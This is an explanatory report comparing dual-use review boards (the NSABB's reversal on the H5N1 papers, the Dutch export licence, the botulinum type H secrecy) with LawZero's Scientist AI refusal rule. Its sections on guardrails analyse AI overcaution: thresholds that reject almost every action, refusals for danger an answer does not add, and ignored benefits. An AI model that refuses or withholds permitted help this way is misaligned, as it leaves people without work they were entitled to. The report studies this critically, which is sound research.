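# Human Review Bodies That Withheld Dual-Use Findings, and What They Teach About Automated Refusal

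## What is a dual-use finding, and why compare review boards with an AI that refuses?

A dual-use finding is a result or method that can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a locksmith might discover a quick way to open the most common front-door lock in a city. Residents who hear of it can change their locks and the manufacturer can fix the design, but burglars can use it to break in. The locksmith has no obvious way to tell the residents without also telling the burglars.

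Since 1939 scientists and governments have set up review bodies, such as boards, offices and committees, that decide, or advise whoever decides, whether people may communicate a research finding. Physicists, cryptographers, former intelligence officers and biologists have all dealt with them. Companies that build AI systems now face the same problem when people ask these systems questions about chemistry or computer security, some of which should perhaps go unanswered. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues have written a rule, in symbols, for when an AI should refuse. The rule is explicit enough to compare with the instructions that governments and journals gave their reviewers.

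### What a reviewer can choose

In American policy, "dual use" first meant research with both civilian and military applications, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Nuclear physics was the classic example. The term could even be positive, since military research sometimes led to civilian products. Fear of terrorism in the late 1990s, and then the anthrax letters of 2001, turned attention to biology. In 2004 a committee chaired by Gerald Fink described a "dual use dilemma", in which the same technologies can improve human life and help bioterrorists. A year later the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise it on such work.

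Almost any result in the life sciences could count as dual use, so the board defined a smaller category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), which it defined as research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or matériel. How much research falls into this category depends largely on how one interprets "reasonably" and "directly". The definition only identifies work that deserves a closer look, and leaves open what to do with it.

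The locksmith has roughly the same options as any reviewer. Full release means publishing everything. Redaction means announcing that the lock is weak but leaving out the trick, which works only if burglars can't figure it out themselves. Controlled access means sharing the details only with approved people, such as the manufacturer and licensed colleagues, and requires someone to maintain the list. Delay means waiting to publish until better locks are on sale. Suppression means telling nobody.

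Real disputes often move between these. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish a mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply when a US health official wrote to object. The journal delayed the paper while its representatives met with government representatives. The NSABB's best-known case was about whether to redact two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus.

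### Two ways to be wrong

Wrongful release means releasing information that does more harm than good, and wrongful withholding means keeping back information that would have done more good than harm. Both errors are defined by their consequences, so a careful reviewer can commit either one through bad luck.

Wrongly releasing a finding tends to leave more evidence than wrongly withholding it. If burglars use a trick that a locksmith published, there are break-ins, police reports and a dated article, though the article may be blamed unfairly if a burglar found the trick alone. If the locksmith withholds the trick and a burglar works it out independently, the householder has no idea that a locksmith could have warned her. The loss is even harder to trace in research, because the laboratory that would have built on the result does not know it exists. Outsiders who might show that the decision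 to withhold was mistaken cannot do so, because they cannot read the finding.

Reviewers can expect to be held responsible if they approve a paper that later helps an attacker, but they will seldom hear again about a useful paper they blocked. We would therefore expect review bodies to lean towards withholding, and companies that tune an AI's refusals to lean towards refusing. But review bodies don't always withhold. In 2005 the NSABB approved publication of a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which caused a pandemic that killed 40 to 50 million people.

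A further difficulty is that reviewers deciding whether to publish a paper unredacted know what they want to prevent but not how likely it is. The National Academies frame this as the difference between risk, where the odds can be calculated, and uncertainty, where the possible outcomes are known but cannot be assigned probabilities. A human board can still argue its way to a verdict under uncertainty, but a rule that compares a probability with a threshold cannot be applied without that probability.

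### An AI that predicts and withholds

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a source for such numbers. Their main worry was AI agents, systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals and may come to pursue goals that nobody gave them. They suggested building a "Scientist AI" instead, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories about the causes of what people have observed, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The method is Bayesian, which means that the system considers many theories and weights each by its prior plausibility and its fit with the evidence. A probability in this sense is a degree of belief given the data, so the system can always produce one, even where the National Academies would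 speak of uncertainty, but it may not be trustworthy.

People can misuse an AI system even if it has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues mention users who could design bioweapons or tailor propaganda with it. They propose a guardrail, a second copy of the predictor that checks outputs before they are released. The guardrail estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and blocks the output if that probability is too high. They add that technical measures alone cannot deal with misuse, and that laws and treaties are also needed.

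Written for questions and answers, the refusal rule is

$$\text{refuse if } P(H = 1 \mid x, a, c) > C.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $a$ the proposed answer and $c$ the context. $H$ equals 1 if a harm the designers specified occurs. The system refuses when the estimated probability of that harm is above $C$, the harm threshold.

Much depends on how the system estimates harm when its theories disagree. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Suppose three members estimate the chance that the locksmith's article will cause a wave of burglaries. The first, whose theory has a weight of 0.6, says 1%; the second, with a weight of 0.3, says 5%; and the third, with a weight of 0.1, says 60%. The weighted average is 8.1%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold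 allows the article. But the average could give too little weight to a lone member who is right. The cautious alternative is to use the estimate from the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. Here that is the third theory (0.06, against 0.006 and 0.015), so the estimate becomes 60% and the guardrail refuses.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the cautious estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm, given enough independent observations from a stable source and provided the true theory is among the candidates. This protects against underestimating the probability, but the estimate can still be far too high.

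In their experiment, a simulated agent chose among ten slot-machine arms for up to 25 rounds, and the machine exploded, ending the game, whenever a payout passed a set limit. Reward and danger came from the same arms, much as they come from the same dual-use finding. Over 10,000 games, guardrails that accounted for even quite improbable theories rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. The paper lists how to limit this overcaution as its first open problem.

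The same experiment shows that a threshold can also be too lax over many decisions. If every action carries a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of disaster over 25 actions is about 93%. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities lost many games at that setting. This accumulated risk hardly matters for a body like the NSABB, which had reviewed only a few manuscripts by 2017, but it matters for an AI system that may answer questions all day.

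### The 2026 version of the rule

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, now develops the Scientist AI. Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 its researchers published a formal safety argument, and with it a changed rule. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, no longer look at the probability of harm as such. They compare the harm expected if the system releases an answer with the harm expected if it stays silent, and withhold the answer when

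$$\operatorname{logit} P(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid c, \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha,$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds, and $\alpha$ is the new threshold.

The new rule is better for dual-use questions because it counts only the danger that release adds. If every burglar in the city already knows the trick, burglaries are likely whether or not the locksmith publishes, so the old rule would require refusal because of a danger the article does not increase. Human reviewers make the same allowance when they ask whether a result is already public.

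However, raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only about 0.4. With $\alpha$ set at 1, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second, even though the second adds ten percentage points to the chance of the same harm and the first adds less than one. Withholding an answer because of a tenfold rise is sensible for a catastrophe that is normally very unlikely, but for common harms the ordering looks backwards.

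The safety argument concerns the danger that training produces a predictor which underestimates harm in a coordinated way, as if it had hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues place deliberate human misuse outside its scope, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, repeats the exclusion. Dual-use review boards exist to guard against misuse by other people. The 2025 proposal offers the guardrail as a defence against misuse, but the 2026 theorem gives no assurance about how well it would work for that purpose.

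The full system is also still a plan. LawZero (2026) announced in late July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. Introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin noted that critics doubt the approach would be technically sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. We can examine the rule without settling that dispute. Current chat models raise the same questions, though less neatly, and researchers already measure their refusals.

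### The missing benefit

Neither version of the rule accounts for the good an answer might do, although review bodies usually have instructions to consider it. In a joint statement in 2003, the editors of major life-science journals said that an editor may sometimes conclude that "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits", and should then have the paper modified or not publish it. They didn't say how to weigh harm against benefit, and in 2017 the National Academies found that there were still no agreed guidelines for doing so.

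Let $b$ be the good that releasing a finding would do, $h$ the size of the harm and $p$ the probability that release causes it. Someone who weighs benefit against expected harm releases the finding when $b > ph$, that is, when $p < b/h$. A fixed threshold $C$ on $p$ leaves out benefit, so it gives the same verdicts only if $b/h$ is the same for every question. Whoever sets $C$ has therefore made a single judgment about benefit for all questions. Suppose the harm is 1,000 units and the probability 2%, for an expected harm of 20. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would refuse both an answer worth 50 to a vaccine laboratory, which should be released, and one worth 1 to someone browsing idly, which should not.

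There is a case for keeping the threshold fixed. Claims of benefit are hard to check, and if a system relaxed its threshold for worthy purposes, many people would soon claim to have one. When the harm is enormous, $b/h$ is tiny for almost any $b$, so a fixed threshold loses little. This argument is persuasive for pandemics but weak for the locksmith, and most dual-use questions probably lie between the two.

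Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes withholding is the conservative choice, and they say the threshold needs separate analysis where silence itself carries risk. Wrongful withholding is one such risk. A designer could account for some of it by widening $H$ to include harms that follow from silence, such as a patient going untreated. Designers choose $H$, and Bengio and colleagues do not specify how they should do so.

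### Six questions for any reviewer

Because review committees and AI guardrails differ so much, this report compares them using the same six questions.

1. What does the reviewer review? A journal editor sees a finished manuscript, and by then, as Fink's committee observed, the authors may already have described the work at meetings and to colleagues. The guardrail checks a single question with its proposed answer.

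2. By what test? The journal editors weigh harm against benefit. The guardrail compares estimated harm with a threshold. A third kind of reviewer consults a list of forbidden topics and does no weighing at all.

3. Who decides? Advice and decision can come apart: the NSABB suggested changes to the 1918 influenza paper, and *Science* printed it without them. With the guardrail, software issues each refusal, but the people who chose $H$ and the threshold settled a large part of the matter beforehand.

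4. On what information? A board can telephone the authors or call in a specialist. The guardrail has its training data and whatever context the surrounding software passes to it, which may include earlier queries. An honest estimate can still miss a hazard on which the data are silent.

5. What happens by default? A Reagan-era directive made open release the normal course for American research unless the government had classified it, so the burden fell on whoever wanted secrecy. With the cautious guardrail of 2024, one plausible theory that predicts harm can be enough for a refusal, and thin evidence leaves more such theories standing.

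6. How can someone undo the decision? Nobody can recall a published finding, whereas a board can release tomorrow what it withheld today, and this is a real argument for caution. But somebody has to know that there is a decision to reopen. The authors of a rejected manuscript know, and can complain. Bengio and colleagues would let the guardrail pass doubtful queries to humans, which helps the person asking only if one of those humans has the time to read them.

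## How did a US advisory board judge the H5N1 papers, and why did it reverse itself?

In November 2011 the NSABB advised that two papers on bird flu be published only without their crucial details. Four months later it advised that both be published. Because the board and the experiments were the same each time, the case helps show what leads a review body to release or withhold findings.

### What the two papers found

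H5N1 bird flu began infecting people in 1997. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all of these people caught the virus from poultry, because it doesn't pass easily from person to person. Health officials wanted to know whether it could ever start to do so, so that governments could decide whether to prepare vaccines against it or spend the money on more likely threats.

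The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid two virologists to look into this. Ron Fouchier worked at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Using different methods, both groups produced viruses derived from H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people in flu research. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

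This warned health officials that H5N1 might one day cause a pandemic naturally, and gave them something to look for in wild viruses. But the papers also explained how to make a virus that spreads between mammals, starting from one that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The true death rate was disputed. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts that the virologist Peter Palese thought the official figure was too high because it missed people with mild or unnoticed infections, while the public-health researcher Michael Osterholm and a co-author thought the evidence supported it.

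Fouchier made the alarm worse. He told a conference in Malta in September 2011 that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid", according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*.

People feared accidents as well as terrorism, since laboratories less careful than Fouchier's might repeat the work. The terrorism risk depended largely on what the papers would add to what an attacker could already find. Fouchier and two colleagues argued that the papers would add nothing, because others had already published methods for making similar viruses. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, replied that a paper also gathers scattered information into one clear account, which can take a lot of time and skill. Enemark also cited research on weapons programmes which found that much of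 the ability to use such knowledge depends on how a team is organised and managed, which a paper doesn't convey. Gathering the information makes release look more dangerous, and the need for a well-run team makes it look less so, but nobody had measured either effect.

### The first review

Fink's committee had recommended a national board, and in June 2005 the NIH director swore in the NSABB's first 23 members, who came from biology, medicine, law and national security. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the board mainly wrote general guidelines and was not officially responsible for reviewing papers, though the NIH occasionally asked it to. Members held security clearances. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that they had no legal power to stop or change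 a publication.

In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, writes that the NIH had funded both projects without noticing that they might produce dual-use results, even though the work fell squarely within the experiment types that Fink's committee had said deserved scrutiny. Ehrlich adds that White House national security staff saw the finished manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, which turned to the board.

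On 12 October 2011, eight members of the board began receiving packages containing the manuscripts, with instructions to protect them and destroy them after reading. The other members soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks, they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. Imperiale (2012), a virologist on the board, estimated that the affair eventually took thousands of hours of members' time away from their regular jobs.

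Some members changed their minds during the calls. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall had worried that redaction was a slippery slope, but the data and the expert analysis convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat. Osterholm, also a member, repeatedly pointed out that nobody could take the papers back once they were published.

On 21 November the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Approved scientists and health officials would get those details separately. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the vote was unanimous. The department accepted the advice and made it public in December. Both journals agreed to follow it, although *Science* wanted a written government plan for getting the details to every responsible scientist who asked.

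The government had no such plan. The board's advice depended on a system of controlled access that did not yet exist, though the board had urged the government to create one. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, later said that everyone had hated the idea: the authors, the people who would not get the data, and the officials who couldn't work out how to do it.

The board also had difficulty defending itself. Its members had sworn to keep the manuscripts confidential, and Ehrlich writes that people who had not read the manuscripts relied on guesses and inaccurate leaks, which the members were not free to correct.

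### The meeting in Geneva

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. In mid-February the WHO convened 22 scientists and health officials, most of them flu researchers, in Geneva. They recommended publishing both papers in full because they thought the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring wild viruses outweighed the risks.

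They also saw a diplomatic problem with controlled access. Under a 2011 agreement, countries supply flu virus samples and expect to share in the benefits of the research. H5N1 had threatened Indonesian poultry farmers with ruin. If Indonesian officials heard that the United States was withholding results about the virus, they might stop sending samples, and the world would lose early warning of the pandemic the board feared.

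Imperiale noted that a group made up mostly of scientists had reached a different conclusion from a board with a wider membership. The difference could reflect expertise or self-interest, since the flu researchers understood the virus better than most of the board did but also wanted to be able to publish similar work.

At the Geneva meeting, Fouchier and Kawaoka explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, which not everyone had understood. The NIH asked them for revised manuscripts and reconvened the board.

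### The second review

The board met behind closed doors at the NIH on 29 and 30 March. Members read the revised manuscripts in silence for two hours. They heard from both authors and reportedly questioned Fouchier for two hours. They also received unpublished data on H5N1 in the field and a classified security briefing. About 60 administrators, officials and non-voting members watched.

In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the NSABB favoured unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant and near-term risk to public health and safety, or the risks of misuse were so great that no amount of benefit could justify them.

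This test presumes release, so whoever wants secrecy has to show that a condition holds. Like the guardrail's harm threshold, the first condition depends only on whether the danger is great enough, regardless of benefit, although the board put no number on "significant" or "near-term". In the autumn, the board had instead said that the harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. A nearly useless paper that might help an attacker in 20 years could fail the autumn standard but pass the March one. Imperiale later argued for the opposite default, in which those who want to publish must show that the risks are insignificant, yet he had favoured publishing both papers.

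The members divided over Fouchier's manuscript. Their findings, side by side, were these:

| Issue | Majority (12 members) | Minority (6 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the information soon? | No. The data are "not immediately enabling". | Yes. The data are "immediately and directly enabling". |
| How dangerous is the virus? | It does not appear to be both highly pathogenic (able to cause severe disease) and able to spread through the air between ferrets. | It does spread through the air, and appears as pathogenic as the natural strain it came from. |
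| Would the results help surveillance? | They may. New field data suggest that knowing which changes matter could improve monitoring, risk assessment and the choice of vaccines. | Perhaps not soon. Wild viruses may evolve differently, and watching for the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. |
| Could health agencies act on them? | They would help officials prepare where the virus is common. | Existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible virus in time to stop its spread. |
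| What would withholding cost? | It could damage the international cooperation on which pandemic preparedness depends. | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of release are unlikely to arrive in full in the near term. |

The disagreement in the second row is about a fact rather than values. All 18 members had read the same manuscript and questioned its author, but they could not agree on whether the virus was both deadly and contagious. Keim said even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy about this.

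The board voted 12–6 to communicate the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. It voted unanimously to release Kawaoka's paper in full. Kawaoka had used less virulent strains, and the members who voted against Fouchier's paper considered Kawaoka's less useful to an attacker.

Although the majority supported publishing Fouchier's paper, it advised against including additional information that would help someone build a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggested that this meant an unpublished result Fouchier had mentioned at the meeting.

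### Why did the board change its advice?

The official explanation is that the board had better information, because the revised manuscripts were clearer about how dangerous the viruses were. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that Fouchier's virus had not killed any ferrets that caught it through the air, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). If members had believed in November that the virus was deadly when caught that way, this was a good reason to change their votes. But David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said that nothing new had convinced him that the virus was less virulent than its natural parent. He also said he had not had time to assess some of the new data, which no one had peer reviewed yet.

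The field data and the security briefing are harder for outsiders to judge because the data were unpublished and the briefing was secret. The board said the field data made the surveillance benefit more convincing. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the board did not say how much weight it gave this or any other factor.

A different explanation is that the board could no longer choose its preferred option, controlled access to the details, and was left with full publication or none. Francis Collins, the NIH director, told the meeting that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up controlled access quickly. American export law exempts research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Details held back for security reasons could lose that exemption, and then even showing them to a foreign colleague inside the United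 States might require a licence. Controlled access would also have required someone to decide who qualified, store the details and punish leaks, all across borders.

Several members later said this had mattered. Imperiale called it a "binary choice". Ken Berns, another member, told Holtcamp that officials had found they couldn't make redaction work, because no good international mechanism existed for passing on the details and no agency was willing to take on the job. Keim and several others still thought controlled access would have been best.

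Losing an option can reverse a vote without changing anyone's opinion of the danger. Suppose full release would do 10 units of good, controlled access would keep 8 of them and cut the expected harm to a fifth, and suppression would be worth zero. If one member puts the expected harm of full release at 6 units, full release is worth 4 and controlled access is worth 6.8 (8 minus 1.2). If a colleague puts the harm at 12, full release is worth −2 and controlled access is worth 5.6. In November both vote for controlled access, and the board is unanimous. In March that option is gone, so with the same estimates, the first member votes to publish and the second votes to suppress.

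This fits both the pattern of a unanimous vote followed by a split one and what the members said. It doesn't rule out the official explanation, since the clarified data may also have lowered some members' estimates. The two votes in March show that the content of the papers mattered, because the same six people, at the same meeting and with the same options, approved Kawaoka's paper and rejected Fouchier's. We can't separate the two causes for the other 12, but from their statements I think the loss of controlled access probably mattered at least as much as the new data.

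### Was the meeting fair?

In a leaked letter of 12 April, Osterholm wrote that the meeting's agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that Osterholm complained that the meeting favoured flu researchers with a stake in the outcome, that nobody who worked in front-line surveillance was there to say whether the data would be useful, and that disinterested experts he had recommended were not invited. He described the security briefing as one of the most incomplete he had ever attended. He also thought that dropping controlled access only postponed the problem, since Fouchier already had another worrying result.

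Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, answered point by point in a letter on 25 April. CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes, summarised the letter in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Patterson said that the NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comments or suggested experts from Osterholm. She said that a Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had spoken for surveillance, and that many members had told her the briefing was thorough and helpful. She also denied that the board had reconsidered its advice, because it had judged revised manuscripts and not the original ones.

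Osterholm and Patterson contradict each other about whether he suggested experts, and the public record doesn't show who is right. Patterson's point about the agenda is fair, but a list of speakers can be unbalanced even if a member didn't object to it beforehand. Her last point is technically correct but explains little, since the experiments had not changed.

A more general worry was that the NIH had paid for the research, ran the board that judged it, and funded many of the board's scientists. Imperiale admitted that the thought of going against his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, a non-voting board member who headed the NIH institute that funded both projects, called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous". Ehrlich wanted to replace the board with an independent presidential commission that had its own staff and budget. The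 agency that funded a project would have only a limited part in the commission's discussion of it.

The first vote is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, because the same NIH-funded scientists had unanimously recommended redacting NIH-funded work, which embarrassed the NIH. But a funder can influence a board without threatening anyone. The NIH chose when the board met again and invited the speakers, and its director, Francis Collins, told the members that their preferred option was unworkable. Even if he was right, the members had little chance to check.

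### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also reviewed Fouchier's paper and, unlike the US board, could block its publication. In March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit. The requirement came from a 2009 EU regulation meant to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its list of controlled items includes highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and the technology for producing them. Nobody had applied the regulation to a scientific manuscript before. Deliberately breaking it could bring up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

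Fouchier first said he would submit the paper without a permit, then applied for one under protest. The government granted it on 27 April. Bleker (2012), the state secretary responsible, told parliament in a brief letter, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, that the decision took into account the NSABB's positive advice and the American government's acceptance of it. The NSABB, which had no legal power in the United States, had therefore helped to shape a Dutch licensing decision. It is not clear how else the Dutch government weighed the risks and benefits. Enemark doubts that it could have done so rigorously, because there were no undisputed data from which to calculate probabilities and no common scale for comparing public health with national security.

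Erasmus challenged the permit requirement in court, claiming the regulation's exemptions for information already in the public domain and for basic scientific research. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both claims. The court found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods and that *Science*'s willingness to publish the work was a sign that it was new. It also held that making the virus airborne was a practical goal, so the research was not basic, and that individual researchers could not decide this for themselves.

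The argument from novelty would put almost any publishable paper on a listed virus outside the public-domain exemption, because journals publish papers that report something new. Fouchier told CIDRAP News (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*) that hundreds of papers a year might need permits across the EU. He also pointed out that H7N9, another bird flu virus he planned to study, was not on the list.

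In mid-2015, after three years of litigation, the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the law had required Fouchier to get a permit. The court found that Erasmus had suffered no damage, because it had applied for a permit and received one, and that the lower court should therefore never have heard the case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, told The Trench that a researcher who wanted an answer would have to go to court before applying for a permit, or after being refused one. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the appeal court's decision left its export controls intact.

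Enemark proposed giving governments the choice that the NSABB had lost. Under a "targeted export" permit, a government could license researchers to send their full findings to a list of named recipients. This would be less intrusive than censorship and less risky than publication, but officials would still have to decide who belonged on the list.

### What happened after publication

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) blamed the export procedure for the gap. That can't be the whole reason, because Fouchier's paper appeared eight weeks after he got the permit, and *Science* had said in March that the paper needed more peer review and editing. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of risks and benefits, which favoured full publication.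 Its editors announced that they would not consider redacting key details from any paper in future. The editors of *Science* still supported an international system of controlled access.

The researchers extended their 60-day pause several times and ended it in January 2013, after about a year. American policy shifted towards reviewing such projects before funding them, so that a board would no longer discover the problem only after a manuscript was finished.

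Flu laboratories have since used this kind of knowledge to check the genomes of wild H5N1 viruses for signs of adaptation to mammals, which is some of the benefit the majority expected. It is much harder to say how much these two papers contributed, or whether these checks have ever led a government to act sooner. The minority doubted that surveillance systems could spot a dangerous virus in time, though they had never denied that the data might be useful. Finding such a change in a sample weeks after the virus has spread would not prove them wrong.

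No outbreak or attack has been publicly traced to either paper, but this is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe. Suppose publication added a 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that would kill ten million people. That would mean an average of 10,000 deaths a year, which few reviewers would accept for a modest gain in surveillance. Yet the chance that publication would cause no such pandemic in the following 14 years would still be about 98.6%, compared with 100% if it added no risk.

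The quiet years don't show that the November advice was right either. The journals published both papers, so nobody can know how many useful studies redaction would have prevented, or whether countries would have stopped sharing samples. The government also gave up on controlled access for these papers, which left untested whether approved scientists would have kept the details secret.

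## How did other disputed biology papers turn out?

Journals faced four more disputes over publishing biology papers between 2005 and 2018. In three, they published the papers in full, and nobody has publicly traced an attack or an outbreak to those papers. In the fourth, over a botulinum toxin, the researchers withheld the genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked. Other laboratories eventually tested that belief and found it was wrong.

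### Published in full

In September 2005, the NSABB received its first manuscripts for review, two papers on the 1918 influenza virus, one for *Science* and one for *Nature*. The US health secretary's office had raised concerns about the *Science* paper. The board favoured publishing both, with added passages on the benefits to public health. Those passages might have changed how the public received the papers, but not what an attacker could learn from them. The National Academies quote Donald Kennedy, then the editor of *Science*, who wrote that the government should classify a paper if it was too dangerous to print. No misuse of the papers has become public.

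That same year, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* delayed the paper on the milk supply by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University. Stewart Simonson, the health official who objected, warned of "very serious public health and national security consequences", according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*. The Academy's council decided to publish anyway. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, and the two researchers replied that much of the information was already on the internet. Wein also hoped that publicity would push the government and the food industry to act. At a National Academies workshop, a speaker on the dairy industry's side complained that such debates tend to end with the claim that terrorists already know everything.

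According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Wein and Alberts both accepted that the predicted toll might be too high because dairies had changed their processing since 2001. Simonson's spokesman said that the health department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences. No such attack has followed, but this doesn't show who was right. Publishing the paper is part of the reason if it led dairies to tighten their defences. If nobody was ever going to attempt an attack, though, the paper was harmless but less useful than Wein hoped.

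In January 2018 the virologist David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. A company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine had paid for the work. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated. Evans thought that this was already possible and that governments needed to face it. The paper did not need a government board's approval, and the journal's own dual-use committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. By then it was already public that the team had made horsepox, because Evans had described the work to a World Health Organization committee in 2016 and newspapers had reported it in 2017.

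American policy would not have covered the project either, because horsepox was not on its list of agents. The policy applied to only 15 agents, and only to institutions with federal money for life-science research, as Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, had told the National Academies. Nobody has publicly linked an attempt to make smallpox to the paper. The vaccine that was part of the case for publishing was still only a hope when the committee approved the paper.

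### The toxin with the missing sequence

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health announced what they believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin found in more than 40 years. They had found it in a sample from a sick baby and called it type H. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins against the seven established types. Arnon's tests suggested that none of these antitoxins would stop type H.

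The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put gene sequences in a public database. According to *Scientific American*, the journal's editors made an exception at Arnon's request and planned to add the sequence once someone had made an antitoxin. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported at the time that one editor foresaw no harm from the secrecy beyond the delay.

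This apparently careful compromise gave a reason for secrecy and a condition for ending it, but the secrecy delayed the work needed to meet that condition. Other laboratories needed the sequence, or the bacterial strain that made the toxin, to develop an antitoxin or test the existing ones. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) made the same criticism in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* and concluded that too much caution can get in the way of assessing a risk.

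#### Who decided to withhold it?

For several months, the public was misinformed about who had wanted the sequence withheld. The journal's editors wrote that a government committee had approved the manuscripts, and the California department told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld. Korch (2014) replied for the federal health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that officials had never seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. The California department admitted its mistake in April 2014. An editor of the journal told NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) that withholding the sequence had been Arnon's plan.

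In May 2012 Arnon met officials from four federal agencies, who asked for the strain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had first requested it in 2011 and did not get it until January 2014. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla, who ran biodefence research at the NIH, wrote to Arnon that if the talks went on like this he would "simply declare defeat" over what might be a serious gap in the country's defences.

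One of the journal's outside reviewers had objected to the plan, writing that without the sequences "this paper provides little value for medicine, public health or biodefense efforts". The same reviewer agreed that immediate release was too risky and suggested holding the whole paper for a year or two until there was a countermeasure.

#### What the other laboratories found

Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had also asked for the strain or sequence and received neither. Using only the published data, he argued in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014) that the toxin was probably a hybrid of two known types. In Arnon's own experiments, a combination of existing antitoxins had protected mice.

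Johnson was right about the hybrid. Scientists at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin found that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile neutralised the toxin. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, and guessed that it might have been weaker. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew the early results, published the sequence in December 2014. The full antitoxin study appeared in June 2015.

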